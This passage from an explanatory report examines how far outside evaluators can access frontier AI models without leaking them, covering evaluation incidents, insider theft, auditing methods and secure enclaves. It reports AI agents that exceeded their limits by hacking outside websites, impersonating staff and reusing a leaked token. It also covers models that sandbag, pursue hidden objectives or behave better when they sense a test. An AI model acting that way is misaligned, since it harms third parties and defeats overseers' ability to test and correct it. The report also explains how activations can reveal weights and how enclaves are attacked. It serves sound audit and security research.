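| Runs affected | Seven with Anthropic's models, plus some with OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's | 10 of 122 |

AISI also made a configuration mistake. In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the model couldn't finish the task without breaking the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, because models also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

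Another case came in October 2026, after these had been in the news for months. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff in three events involving a company called Trajectory Labs. They did not reach any private data. This happened during an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so the problem can also arise outside hacking tests.

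### Why these were not thefts of a model

An agent's model usually runs on separate servers from the virtual machine where it carries out commands. The weights stay on the model's servers, which send commands to the virtual machine and receive the results. If the virtual machine is connected to the internet by mistake, the model can act online, but its weights are no easier to copy.

The organisations that the models attacked lost data and had to clean up, but nobody obtained an AI model or the means to build one. Anthropic says that no model copied itself out in any of its three July incidents, and that the tests ran on equipment with no access to its sensitive internal systems. AISI says that none of its agents tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems.

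One small exception was that some of the attack code the models wrote was on the public internet for a time, and anyone who found it could have kept it. The code probably taught attackers little, since most of the techniques the companies have described were basic. During the AISI test, Mythos 5 also left a login token in public, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model, found and used it.

The incidents are still bad news for anyone who wants to give evaluators deeper access. Evaluators often run models with the safeguards off, and Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened at Irregular. (These were not helpful-only versions. They still had their training to refuse, and it didn't stop them.)

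Models used Irregular's systems to attack strangers as early as January, and the most worrying part for developers is that neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew until late July. A dishonest employee copying transcripts would be much harder to notice than a model that scans 9,000 targets, as one of Anthropic's did. Irregular says that hacking tests fill the logs with suspicious activity by design, so ordinary monitoring tools raise alarms about nearly everything. It also says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. And it has to deliver results in about 48 to 72 hours. These are fair reasons for missing a model's mistake, but they would make it just as easy to miss an employee stealing transcripts.

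AISI did better. Its staff started reviewing the model's activity within minutes of the alert and shut down every run within an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, which happened to flag data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.

Irregular says it has no evidence that anybody breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. A firm can also misconfigure its network and still protect its passwords, so the incidents don't show that evaluators' systems leak secrets. If an evaluator had kept a copy of the weights, however, the same mistake could have connected them to the internet while a skilled hacking model was running nearby.

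### Thefts by companies' own staff

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, and did not involve outside access. Ding, who joined the company in 2019, copied more than a thousand confidential files about its AI supercomputing centres from 2022 to 2023. He pasted material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, so Google's systems did not detect the copying immediately. Meanwhile he was working with one Chinese technology company and setting up another. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 and added charges of economic espionage in 2025. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026.

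Ding took material closer to the know-how an auditor might see when checking how a company trains its models, though far more detailed. He didn't take a model's weights. He also had about a year to take the material. An evaluator who gets two weeks with a model through an interface would struggle to collect anything comparable.

Employees have done more documented damage than outside evaluators, but that doesn't show that an individual evaluator is less likely to steal. A large AI company has thousands of employees who work with its secrets every day, while the evaluators who test its models may number a few dozen. Even if an evaluator were ten times as likely as an employee to steal something, employees would still commit most of the thefts. The Ding case is therefore better evidence about where a company should spend most of its security budget than about how far it can trust any particular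 outsider.

### What so few cases can show

No general rule requires AI companies or their evaluators to disclose leaks publicly, so the known cases are mostly those that somebody chose to reveal or couldn't hide. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became public because the leakers posted the files where anyone could find them, and the Mythos Preview case because the group showed a journalist what it had. An intelligence service that copied a model through an evaluator's account would not post the files or go to a journalist, so the theft could remain secret.

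Companies have also kept quiet about security problems. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of it only from a newspaper report in July 2024. More recently, OpenAI said nothing for weeks after a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site and used it as a message board, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google disclosed the Gemini break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said it did not see the episode as misalignment because the model had mistaken the sites for part of the test and had stopped each time.

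Victims can't be relied on to report incidents, because they may not notice them. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations affected in its July report, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence and looked at it only after an unrelated event. It adds that the public accounts are largely self-reported and may change, and Anthropic's did change within six weeks. A leak through an evaluator could easily go unreported in the same way, because the developer and the evaluator would hold all the records and neither would have much reason to publish them.

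Even an honest record would be too short to prove much. Suppose evaluators carry out *n* evaluations, each with the same chance *p* of a leak. The chance that none of them leaks is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each evaluation has probability *p* of causing a leak, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* evaluations falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a higher leak rate would be hard to reconcile with a clean record. The totals for the British and American government institutes add up to about 70 evaluations, so the leak rate could still be as high as 4 per cent per evaluation, or 17 per cent if only a quarter of leaks ever came to light. The true rate is probably much lower, since professional testers have careers and contracts to lose, but that is a judgement about incentives, and 70 evaluations are too few to confirm it.

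The clean record is even weaker evidence about the risk of weights leaking, because few if any of those 70 evaluations seem to have given testers a closed model's weights. It is somewhat stronger evidence about ordinary access through an interface, which evaluators have used for years without a publicly known theft.

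## How much access does a sound test need, and can it be given without handing over the weights?

How much access a tester needs depends on what they want to find out. A large number of ordinary answers from the model is enough for some questions, but on others a tester who sees only answers does no better than chance. Testers rarely need their own copy of the weights, although arrangements that keep the weights with the developer can leak in other ways.

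### What a model's answers can miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main case against relying on a model's answers alone. A tester with black-box access can only try inputs, and a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Such testing can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, even after a million harmless answers. If a model misbehaves only when a request contains a particular nine-digit code, a tester who sends a million random codes has about one chance in a thousand of finding it.

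The result also depends on which questions the tester asks. A developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because the explanation often differs from the reasoning that produced the answer.

White-box access gives testers better ways to search for failures. They can use gradients, which show how a small change to an input or an internal value would raise or lower a score, such as the probability of a harmful reply. Testers can then follow the gradient towards a dangerous input instead of guessing at one. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to attack an open model, then trying the same attacks on the closed ones. Testers can also alter the activations directly, which may trigger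 a failure that nobody has found an input for.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals on a few hundred topics and hope that other topics are similar. With white-box access, the auditor can train a probe to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If no probe succeeds, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics on any topic. A successful probe is weaker evidence that the model panders, because the model may have the information without using it.

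Apollo Research has a newer reason for wanting white-box access, which is that recent models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model wrote before acting. Removing the model's remarks about being in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

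A tester who reads the chain of thought will catch a model's awareness of being tested only if the model writes it down. When Anthropic examined the activations of Mythos Preview, it found signs of unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for written awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions with reduced safeguards. Outsiders should be able to make a model less aware of tests if the developer's own staff can.

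Apollo Research, which wrote the piece with Brundage's institute, AVERI, has an interest in getting deeper access. The piece's two examples also support different requests. The o3 experiment required only permission to edit the model's written reasoning, which is much less sensitive than activations, and a developer could grant it fairly easily. The Mythos Preview findings are better evidence for white-box access, since reading the model's output could not have revealed awareness that the model didn't write down.

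### Experiments with different levels of access

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known experiment on auditors' access. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it thought the automatic graders used in training would score highly, including exploiting the graders' mistakes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this objective or how the model had acquired it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth could only use the model through an API and did not find it.

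*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this result in its review of work on access and lie detection. The result is suggestive, but only one team had shallow access, and it might have failed for other reasons. The successful teams had both weights and training data, so the experiment can't show which mattered. An auditor can search training data for strange documents without looking inside the network. The experiment also included no innocent model, so it didn't test whether the teams would accuse one by mistake.

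In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Britain's AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic gave a team of testers the weights of five models. Two of the models were sandbagging and three were not, though some of the three had odd habits that looked suspicious. After 160 person-hours, the testers had classified only one of the five correctly, when tossing a coin for each would get two or three right on average. The only model they were confident was fit to release was sandbagging.

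The testers had not been allowed to train the models in that round. When they were allowed to, and had another 80 person-hours, they got two right. Training on a single correct worked answer reliably restored a sandbagging model's full ability on that kind of task. It sometimes also raised the score of a model that wasn't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. The testers ran out of time to train on some tasks, and Taylor and colleagues think the testers would otherwise have caught the second sandbagging model.

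This is encouraging for anyone worried about leaks, because the developer can do the training on its own servers. But Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform, and a model that learned to sandbag on its own might be easier or harder to expose.

A larger experiment gives less support to white-box methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made up to ten guesses. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model, by having another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that examined or changed the activations slightly raised the average success rate on some of the easier models,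 from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. One tool meant to make the model more honest cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use good evidence. Human specialists might have learned more from the activations. The most successful tools also let the tester write the beginning of the model's reply or have the model continue raw text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. A developer could allow this without revealing anything about the model's internals.

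### When more data can replace deeper access

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor could make up for shallow access with more queries or more computing power. They varied depth of access, number of queries and computing power together and looked for combinations that produced equally good audits. Each auditor was a probe trained on examples with known answers, and computing power meant the size of the probe.

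Their fairness audit measured the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average for group A − average for group B |

One study tested how access affects audits of 1,650 small classifiers, which sort inputs into two categories. More queries or a bigger probe could reduce the error in the estimated gap between groups by as much as 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. If a lender's model approves about half of all applicants, an auditor who tries 50 applications from each group can estimate the gap to within about 20 percentage points. With 5,000 from each group, the margin falls to about 2 points.

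Access mattered much more when the developer was cheating. In this audit, the developer received one input but reported the model's response to a different one. The lender, for example, might report the decision on a similar applicant whom the model had treated differently. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for one that does no better than guessing.

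An auditor who saw only the decisions of these 1,500 small classifiers scored about 0.50, no matter how many queries they made. On average, seeing the raw score behind each decision added 0.08, the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Goyal and colleagues expect faking the activations of several layers to be harder for a developer than faking a yes-or-no decision, but they didn't test a developer that forged the activations too.

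Their third audit looked for lies by four open language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion weights. Here the auditor could trade data for access to some extent:

| What the probe could see | Transcripts | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text and log-probabilities, but no hidden layers | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer as well | 100 | 0.92 |
| One hidden layer as well | 3,000 | 0.98 |

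The layer nearest the output provided nearly all the benefit, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. In Mistral's model, though, deeper layers kept helping, and extra data could make up for missing layers.

The probes also needed very little information from that layer. Goyal and colleagues averaged the layer's activations over each reply and compressed the result to 256 numbers. For 3,000 transcripts, that comes to about 1.5 megabytes at two bytes per number. The raw activations would take up about 10 gigabytes if the replies averaged 200 tokens and the layer held 8,192 numbers per token. A developer could therefore share a useful summary of one layer and withhold the rest.

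The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. With the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, where a model under pressure picks an answer it wouldn't normally give, more access made the results worse. The probes had probably learned features of the training examples that had little to do with lying in general.

These results are a poor basis for a rule about frontier models. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation audits had only five inputs and three hidden layers. The probes needed hundreds or thousands of examples with known answers, and an auditor who had that many confirmed lies from a frontier model would already know there was a problem. None of the audits tested for dangerous capabilities or allowed fine-tuning, so they can't show how much access a tester would need to find out whether a model could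 help someone make a weapon. They do show that requiring the same depth of access for every audit would expose more than necessary in some cases and too little in others.

### Using a model without holding a copy

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the general approach of letting outsiders use a model through a controlled interface, without giving them a file they could copy. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. The developer can limit who uses the model and for what, and can withdraw a permission that turns out to be dangerous.

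Holding back part of the file is much less effective. When Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT, they left out the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies could be offensive. The release didn't work without that code, but anybody who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot.

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers and reviewed published work to find out what an interface for outside research should offer. Their list includes log-probabilities, fine-tuning, details of the model's training, and versions that stay available long enough to repeat a test. They left out activations and weights, partly because these are sensitive and partly because the methods for studying them were immature. Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview suggests that the second reason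 is weaker now.

In interviews, researchers disagreed about whether an interface could hide a model's internals from someone studying them. One thought a tester could map parts of the model's structure without seeing its numerical values. Another thought any such service would reveal the number and size of the model's components.

The interface for fine-tuning can be quite simple. The tester uploads examples, the developer trains a separate copy of the model on them, and the tester questions that copy. The developer keeps the new weights and deletes them when the test ends. OpenAI offered customers something similar for GPT-3.5 in 2023. Checking the examples for attempts to remove the model's refusals may be hard, though, because there may be very few examples. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, a single example was enough to undo the sandbagging.

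### One request from start to finish

Activations need a more elaborate arrangement. Shevlane suggested that an outside researcher could upload an analysis program, which the developer would run on the model before sending back the results. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which the researcher first practises on a mock model. Suppose a tester has 2,000 laboratory questions and wants to know whether a model is hiding its skill in biology. The request might go like this:

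1. The developer provides a mock model that accepts the same commands as the real one but has different weights. The tester uses it to get the program working.
2. The tester submits the program and the questions, and specifies that the result will be one score per answer.
3. The developer checks that the program won't copy the weights, contact other computers or hide extra data in the scores.
4. The program runs on the developer's servers, where it trains a probe, scores the real model's answers and deletes the activations.
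5. The interface confirms that the result contains 2,000 scores of the agreed length, records the request and sends the scores to the tester.

The scores take up 8 kilobytes at four bytes each. Even if a thief could fill them entirely with stolen weights, copying a 1,000-gigabyte model would take 125 million such requests. A fault in the interface is a more realistic danger, because the tester's program runs close to the weights.

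The risk increases sharply if the developer agrees to send raw activations instead of scores. Much of a language model's work takes the same form as its last step, with a fixed table of weights multiplying a list of numbers:

*y* = *M* × *x*

Here *x* is the list going in, *M* is the table and *y* is the list coming out. A tester who sees both lists for enough tokens can work out the table. If *x* has 8,192 numbers, then 8,192 independent examples let the tester solve for every weight in *M*, apart from rounding errors. Each token supplies one example, so about 6,000 words of text might be enough. The tester could then repeat the calculation for other tables.

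Casper and colleagues warn about this combination of information, and Bucknall and Trager say that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximate the weights fairly easily. But Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be a serious risk. A ban on sharing weights would therefore forbid some fairly harmless requests and allow some very dangerous ones. The developer also has to consider requests together, because a tester could ask for *x* on Monday and *y* on Friday.

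The interface does not make the model's answers any safer. If the tester wants to check the probe by reading the biology answers, the developer has to release them, which carries the usual risks of misuse and distillation.

Information also leaks from the tester to the developer, which has seen the tester's program and all 2,000 questions and could train its next model to do well on them. Brundage and colleagues want testing environments that prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests. But a developer that can't read the program can't check it for theft. The tester also has to trust that the developer ran the program on the right model and didn't change the scores. To solve these problems, both sides could rely on a neutral reviewer or use special hardware that hides each side's material from the other.

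### Secure rooms on site

An interface works best when the tester knows in advance what to ask for. Someone investigating a strange result may want to try fifty small analyses in an afternoon, which is impractical if the developer has to approve each one. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest giving auditors full white-box access in a secure room at the developer's offices, where they could run whatever they liked on the developer's machines but couldn't take a copy of the model with them.

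Companies considering a merger already share secrets in a "clean room", which may be a physical room or an isolated computer system. Only a "clean team" may enter, and its members stay out of business decisions in which they could use what they learned. Brundage and colleagues propose similar arrangements for AI audits, with company-issued laptops that record what the auditor does. The company can also divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. Charnock and colleagues add escorts, background checks and a ban on connecting outside devices to wireless networks.

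Auditors can remember what they read in a secure room, so the room suits studying activations, which nobody can memorise, better than reading a short document about why the latest training run went so well. A room also costs more than a remote interface, because auditors have to travel and the company has to supervise them.

Working on site doesn't guarantee deep access either. Goyal and colleagues note that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved.

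### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues start from how certain an audit needs to be, and then ask what access would provide that certainty. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which includes the access in the levels below it:

| Level | Access | Time | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Several versions of the model through an API, with chain of thought and filters switched off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
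| AAL-2 (moderate) | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; records of computing use; interviews with staff | Months | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any relevant employee or record | Several years | Tampered monitoring systems; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
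| AAL-4 (very high) | Inspection of weights and hardware; tamper-evident logs; unannounced visits by several independent teams | Continuous | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

These levels differ from Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which describe only what the developer provides. An auditor with three weeks of white-box access would have more access to the model than AAL-1 requires, but could still say very little about the company as a whole.

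Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment, and they were unsure of both dates. The cost figures are also very rough guesses.

At the higher levels, auditors need a lot of information about the company as well as the model. To rule out a secret training run, for example, an auditor has to know what all of the company's chips were doing, and activations can't show that. The higher levels also involve more people. AAL-3 involves many subcontractors over several years, and AAL-4 requires separate teams that don't depend on each other, which makes it harder for the company to fool its auditors but easier for information to leak.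 An interface that hides the weights would not remove this risk, because much of the sensitive material would be in records and conversations.

### Why developers refuse

The obvious reason to refuse access is fear of losing the model or the methods behind it. Casper and colleagues reply that developers can use interfaces, secure rooms and contracts to reduce the risk to about the level they already accept from their own employees. That seems plausible for a few well-chosen auditors. It is less convincing for raw activations, since Casper and colleagues say that designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure interface remains an open research problem. They also doubt that a company can discipline an outsider as effectively as an employee without legal backing.

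Some audits may not need deep access. The best methods in AuditBench didn't look inside the model, and a fairness audit gains little from doing so. Some developers have gone further and argued that deep access is unnecessary. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that "there will always be better methods" of checking an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, and "always" is hard to defend after Taylor and colleagues' experiment, in which testers who relied mainly on the model's answers were badly fooled.

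Developers also have practical objections. Staff have to prepare the access and supervise the testers, often just before a launch, when they have the least time. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms to reduce negotiation and a single employee to coordinate the work, but neither would help much if a 20-day test delayed the release. Privacy law may also prevent a company from showing an auditor its training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. A secure interface doesn't automatically solve either legal problem.

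Apollo Research's demand for equal access is a good answer to the objection that white-box methods are too immature. If a developer's own safety team relied on activations to decide that a model was safe, the developer can't easily claim that activations are useless to outsiders. Apollo Research would still let a developer refuse access by showing that it is unnecessary or that an alternative would work as well. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is reasonable because the developer has most of the evidence.

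Brundage and colleagues also say that if a company withholds access without a good reason, the auditor should count this against it in the report, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. Because the auditor and the developer both have an interest in what counts as a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation, and Casper and colleagues want a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and get a ruling. A mediator who understood the algebra of activations could refuse the combination of *x* and *y* and still allow the 2,000 scores.

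## Can hardware and cryptography hide the model from its testers?

When an evaluator sends questions through an ordinary interface, the developer can read them, and the evaluator has to trust the developer about which model answered. Special hardware can help with both problems, and outside evaluators have used it to test one of Google's models. Mathematical proofs and encrypted computation rely less on the hardware, but they are still too slow for a full test of a frontier model.

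### A test inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's owner while the code runs. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. An owner who switches the machine off or pulls out the memory chips should find only scrambled data.

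The two sides also need to know what the enclave's software will do with their secrets. The processor provides attestation, a signed statement that shows which code it is running. It puts each piece of software through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. It then signs the fingerprints with a key that only the chip holds.

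Suppose a developer wants to protect its weights, an evaluator wants to protect 2,000 laboratory questions, and both want a single score. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe procedures that differ in detail but go roughly like this:

1. The two sides agree on a program that will put the questions to the model, mark the answers and report the score.
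2. The developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the questions. Both upload the encrypted files but keep the keys.
3. One side starts the enclave, which loads the program and creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key opens it, and the private key never leaves the enclave.
4. Each side sends the enclave a random number and gets back an attestation containing that number, the program's fingerprint and the enclave's public key. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old attestation as a new one.
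5. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. If everything matches, it locks its own decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and questions, runs the test and sends out the score, with a signed record that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test.
7. The enclave shuts down, which destroys its keys and the contents of its memory.

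A fingerprint is only useful if each side can tell which program it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want anyone who rebuilds the software from public source code to get exactly the same file. Features like remote login also have to be removed from the operating system, or an administrator could log in after step 5 and change the program.

Public source code is a problem for a developer whose code for running the model is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out the sensitive lines. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data anywhere. The evaluator can hide its marking methods in the same way.

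### What each side still has to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip maker. Anyone who obtained its signing keys could fake an enclave, pass the check in step 5 and receive the keys to both the weights and the questions. The lowest layers of software on the chip are closed, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues say the protection should hold unless the chip maker and the cloud provider work together against the user. Most companies can reasonably accept that risk, but a government might not if the chip maker is foreign.

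Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a result harder to fake but a leak more likely, because a thief who breaks into any one enclave gets the weights.

The software around the enclave can fail too. Meta uses enclaves to run AI features on WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that the firm found 28 problems in that system, eight serious enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy protections. Meta has far more security engineers than any AI evaluator, so a small non-profit that built its own system would probably make similar mistakes and find fewer of them.

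### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Four trials give an idea of how far the method has come:

| Trial | Model | Hardware | Whose secrets were real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AISI, 2024 | GPT-2 | An Nvidia H100 AI chip | Nobody's |
| University of Cambridge, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Ordinary processor | Nobody's |
| Tinfoil (an enclave company) and Pour Demain (a think tank), 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion weights | Eight Nvidia H200 AI chips | Nobody's |
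| Google, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | An Nvidia H100 | Both sides' |

The non-profit OpenMined makes PySyft, software for working on data that its owner won't share. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (2024), Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues described what they believed was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from the biology data set CAMEL-bio stood in for AISI's secret questions. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the questions, both organisations approved the code, and the enclave ran it.

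The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so the human steps made up about 96 per cent of the time. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, but it wasn't designed to hide the model's architecture, and large models were left to later work. A large model needs many chips, and the timing of messages between them might reveal something about its design. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone has to be online at once, which is inconvenient for a test that lasts weeks.

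Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models. To fit Llama 3.1 into memory, they compressed each weight to four bits. The enclave then produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. (Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that compares the GPU with an ordinary processor running no enclave.) Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, since the enclave only about doubled the price on the same kind of processor.

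One machine producing 1.84 tokens a second would need about 34 years to generate the two billion tokens of a large evaluation. The compressed model got 51.4 per cent of the questions right on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full version. A tester who examined only the compressed model could miss some dangerous abilities.

Newer hardware has mostly solved the speed problem. Nvidia's H100 has its own enclave mode, and *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown at 4 to 8 per cent. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) found less than 1 per cent extra delay with a 32-billion-weight model and long inputs. But according to the survey, researchers have done little testing on models with 405 billion weights or more.

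*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that in the Tinfoil trial, enclave mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7 per cent in normal use and by 33.4 per cent when the testers also recorded its activations. The chip calculates at nearly full speed in enclave mode, but it has to encrypt everything that passes between it and the main processor. Normally the main processor can send one instruction per token, which starts a stored sequence of hundreds of operations. The recording tool needs those operations to be sent one at a time, so there are many more messages to encrypt. Recording activations in enclave mode would raise a computing bill of $30,000 to about $40,000, a modest price for white-box testing, and McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool would reduce the extra cost.

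GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model, so there were no secret weights to steal. Activations reveal as much about the weights when they leave an enclave as when they leave an ordinary server, so somebody still has to decide which ones to let out. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface with controlled exports for this purpose. It rates the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, but nobody has yet built and tested the interface.

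### Google's double-blind test

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the Gemini trial in August. Google's main concern was contamination, which happens when a model has trained on the test questions and this inflates its score. AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

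According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses. "Frontier-class" overstates the capability of the model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model from 2025. Google had much stronger models by the time of the announcement. The announcement doesn't report the scores or how long the test took, and its figure of less than 5 per cent for the slowdown comes from Nvidia.

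Google also had a lot of control over a system meant to keep secrets from Google. It owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the services that signed and checked the attestation. Some of its code for running the model was too hard to rewrite using public components, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code. AVERI knew about these limitations and accepted them.

These weaknesses threaten the secrecy of the prompts more than that of the model. Google's weights stayed on Google's own machines, so a flaw in the attestation would mostly have harmed AVERI. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that a developer can admit testers without giving them the weights than that testers can hide their prompts from a dishonest developer. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing speed, as the 2024 pilot had suggested. NIST is working with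 OpenMined on this kind of evaluation, with the aim of developing voluntary standards.

### Attacks on enclaves

Security researchers broke into several kinds of enclave in 2025 and 2026. The TEE.fail attack of 2025 defeated the latest protections from all three major chip makers (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). The attacker needs control of the machine's operating system, about three minutes to fit a small device inside, and equipment that costs less than $1,000. With the extracted keys, an attacker can run an AI job outside the enclave and still appear to pass attestation.

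*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a second cheap device in September 2026. The researchers used it to interfere with protected machines on Intel and AMD hardware, and to forge attestations on Intel's. Google's trial used the same Intel technology, though nobody has suggested that anyone attacked the trial.

These attacks require physical access, so the risk depends on who hosts the machine. An evaluator that hosts it could use such a device to try to extract the weights. The developer already has the weights, but if it hosts the machine, it could read the test questions or fake the score. If the main worry is a capability leak, the developer should keep the machine. The evaluator then needs another reason to trust the result, such as tamper-evident seals or a neutral data centre.

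Other attacks need only software. *Mior* (2026) shows how someone who controls the host machine's software can read and change the memory of a protected AMD machine or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* describes another way for privileged software to read data from such machines. Keeping the hardware in a locked room doesn't prevent either attack. Chip makers can often fix faults like these, and attestations include software versions, so a careful user can refuse a machine that lacks the latest fix. Until a fix exists, though, an up-to-date machine can be just as vulnerable as an outdated one.

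An attestation may also come from a genuine enclave while the data goes somewhere else, because attestation confirms which software is running but not where. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research at TU Dresden in which an attacker silently redirected a connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a particular connection, and none stopped the attack.

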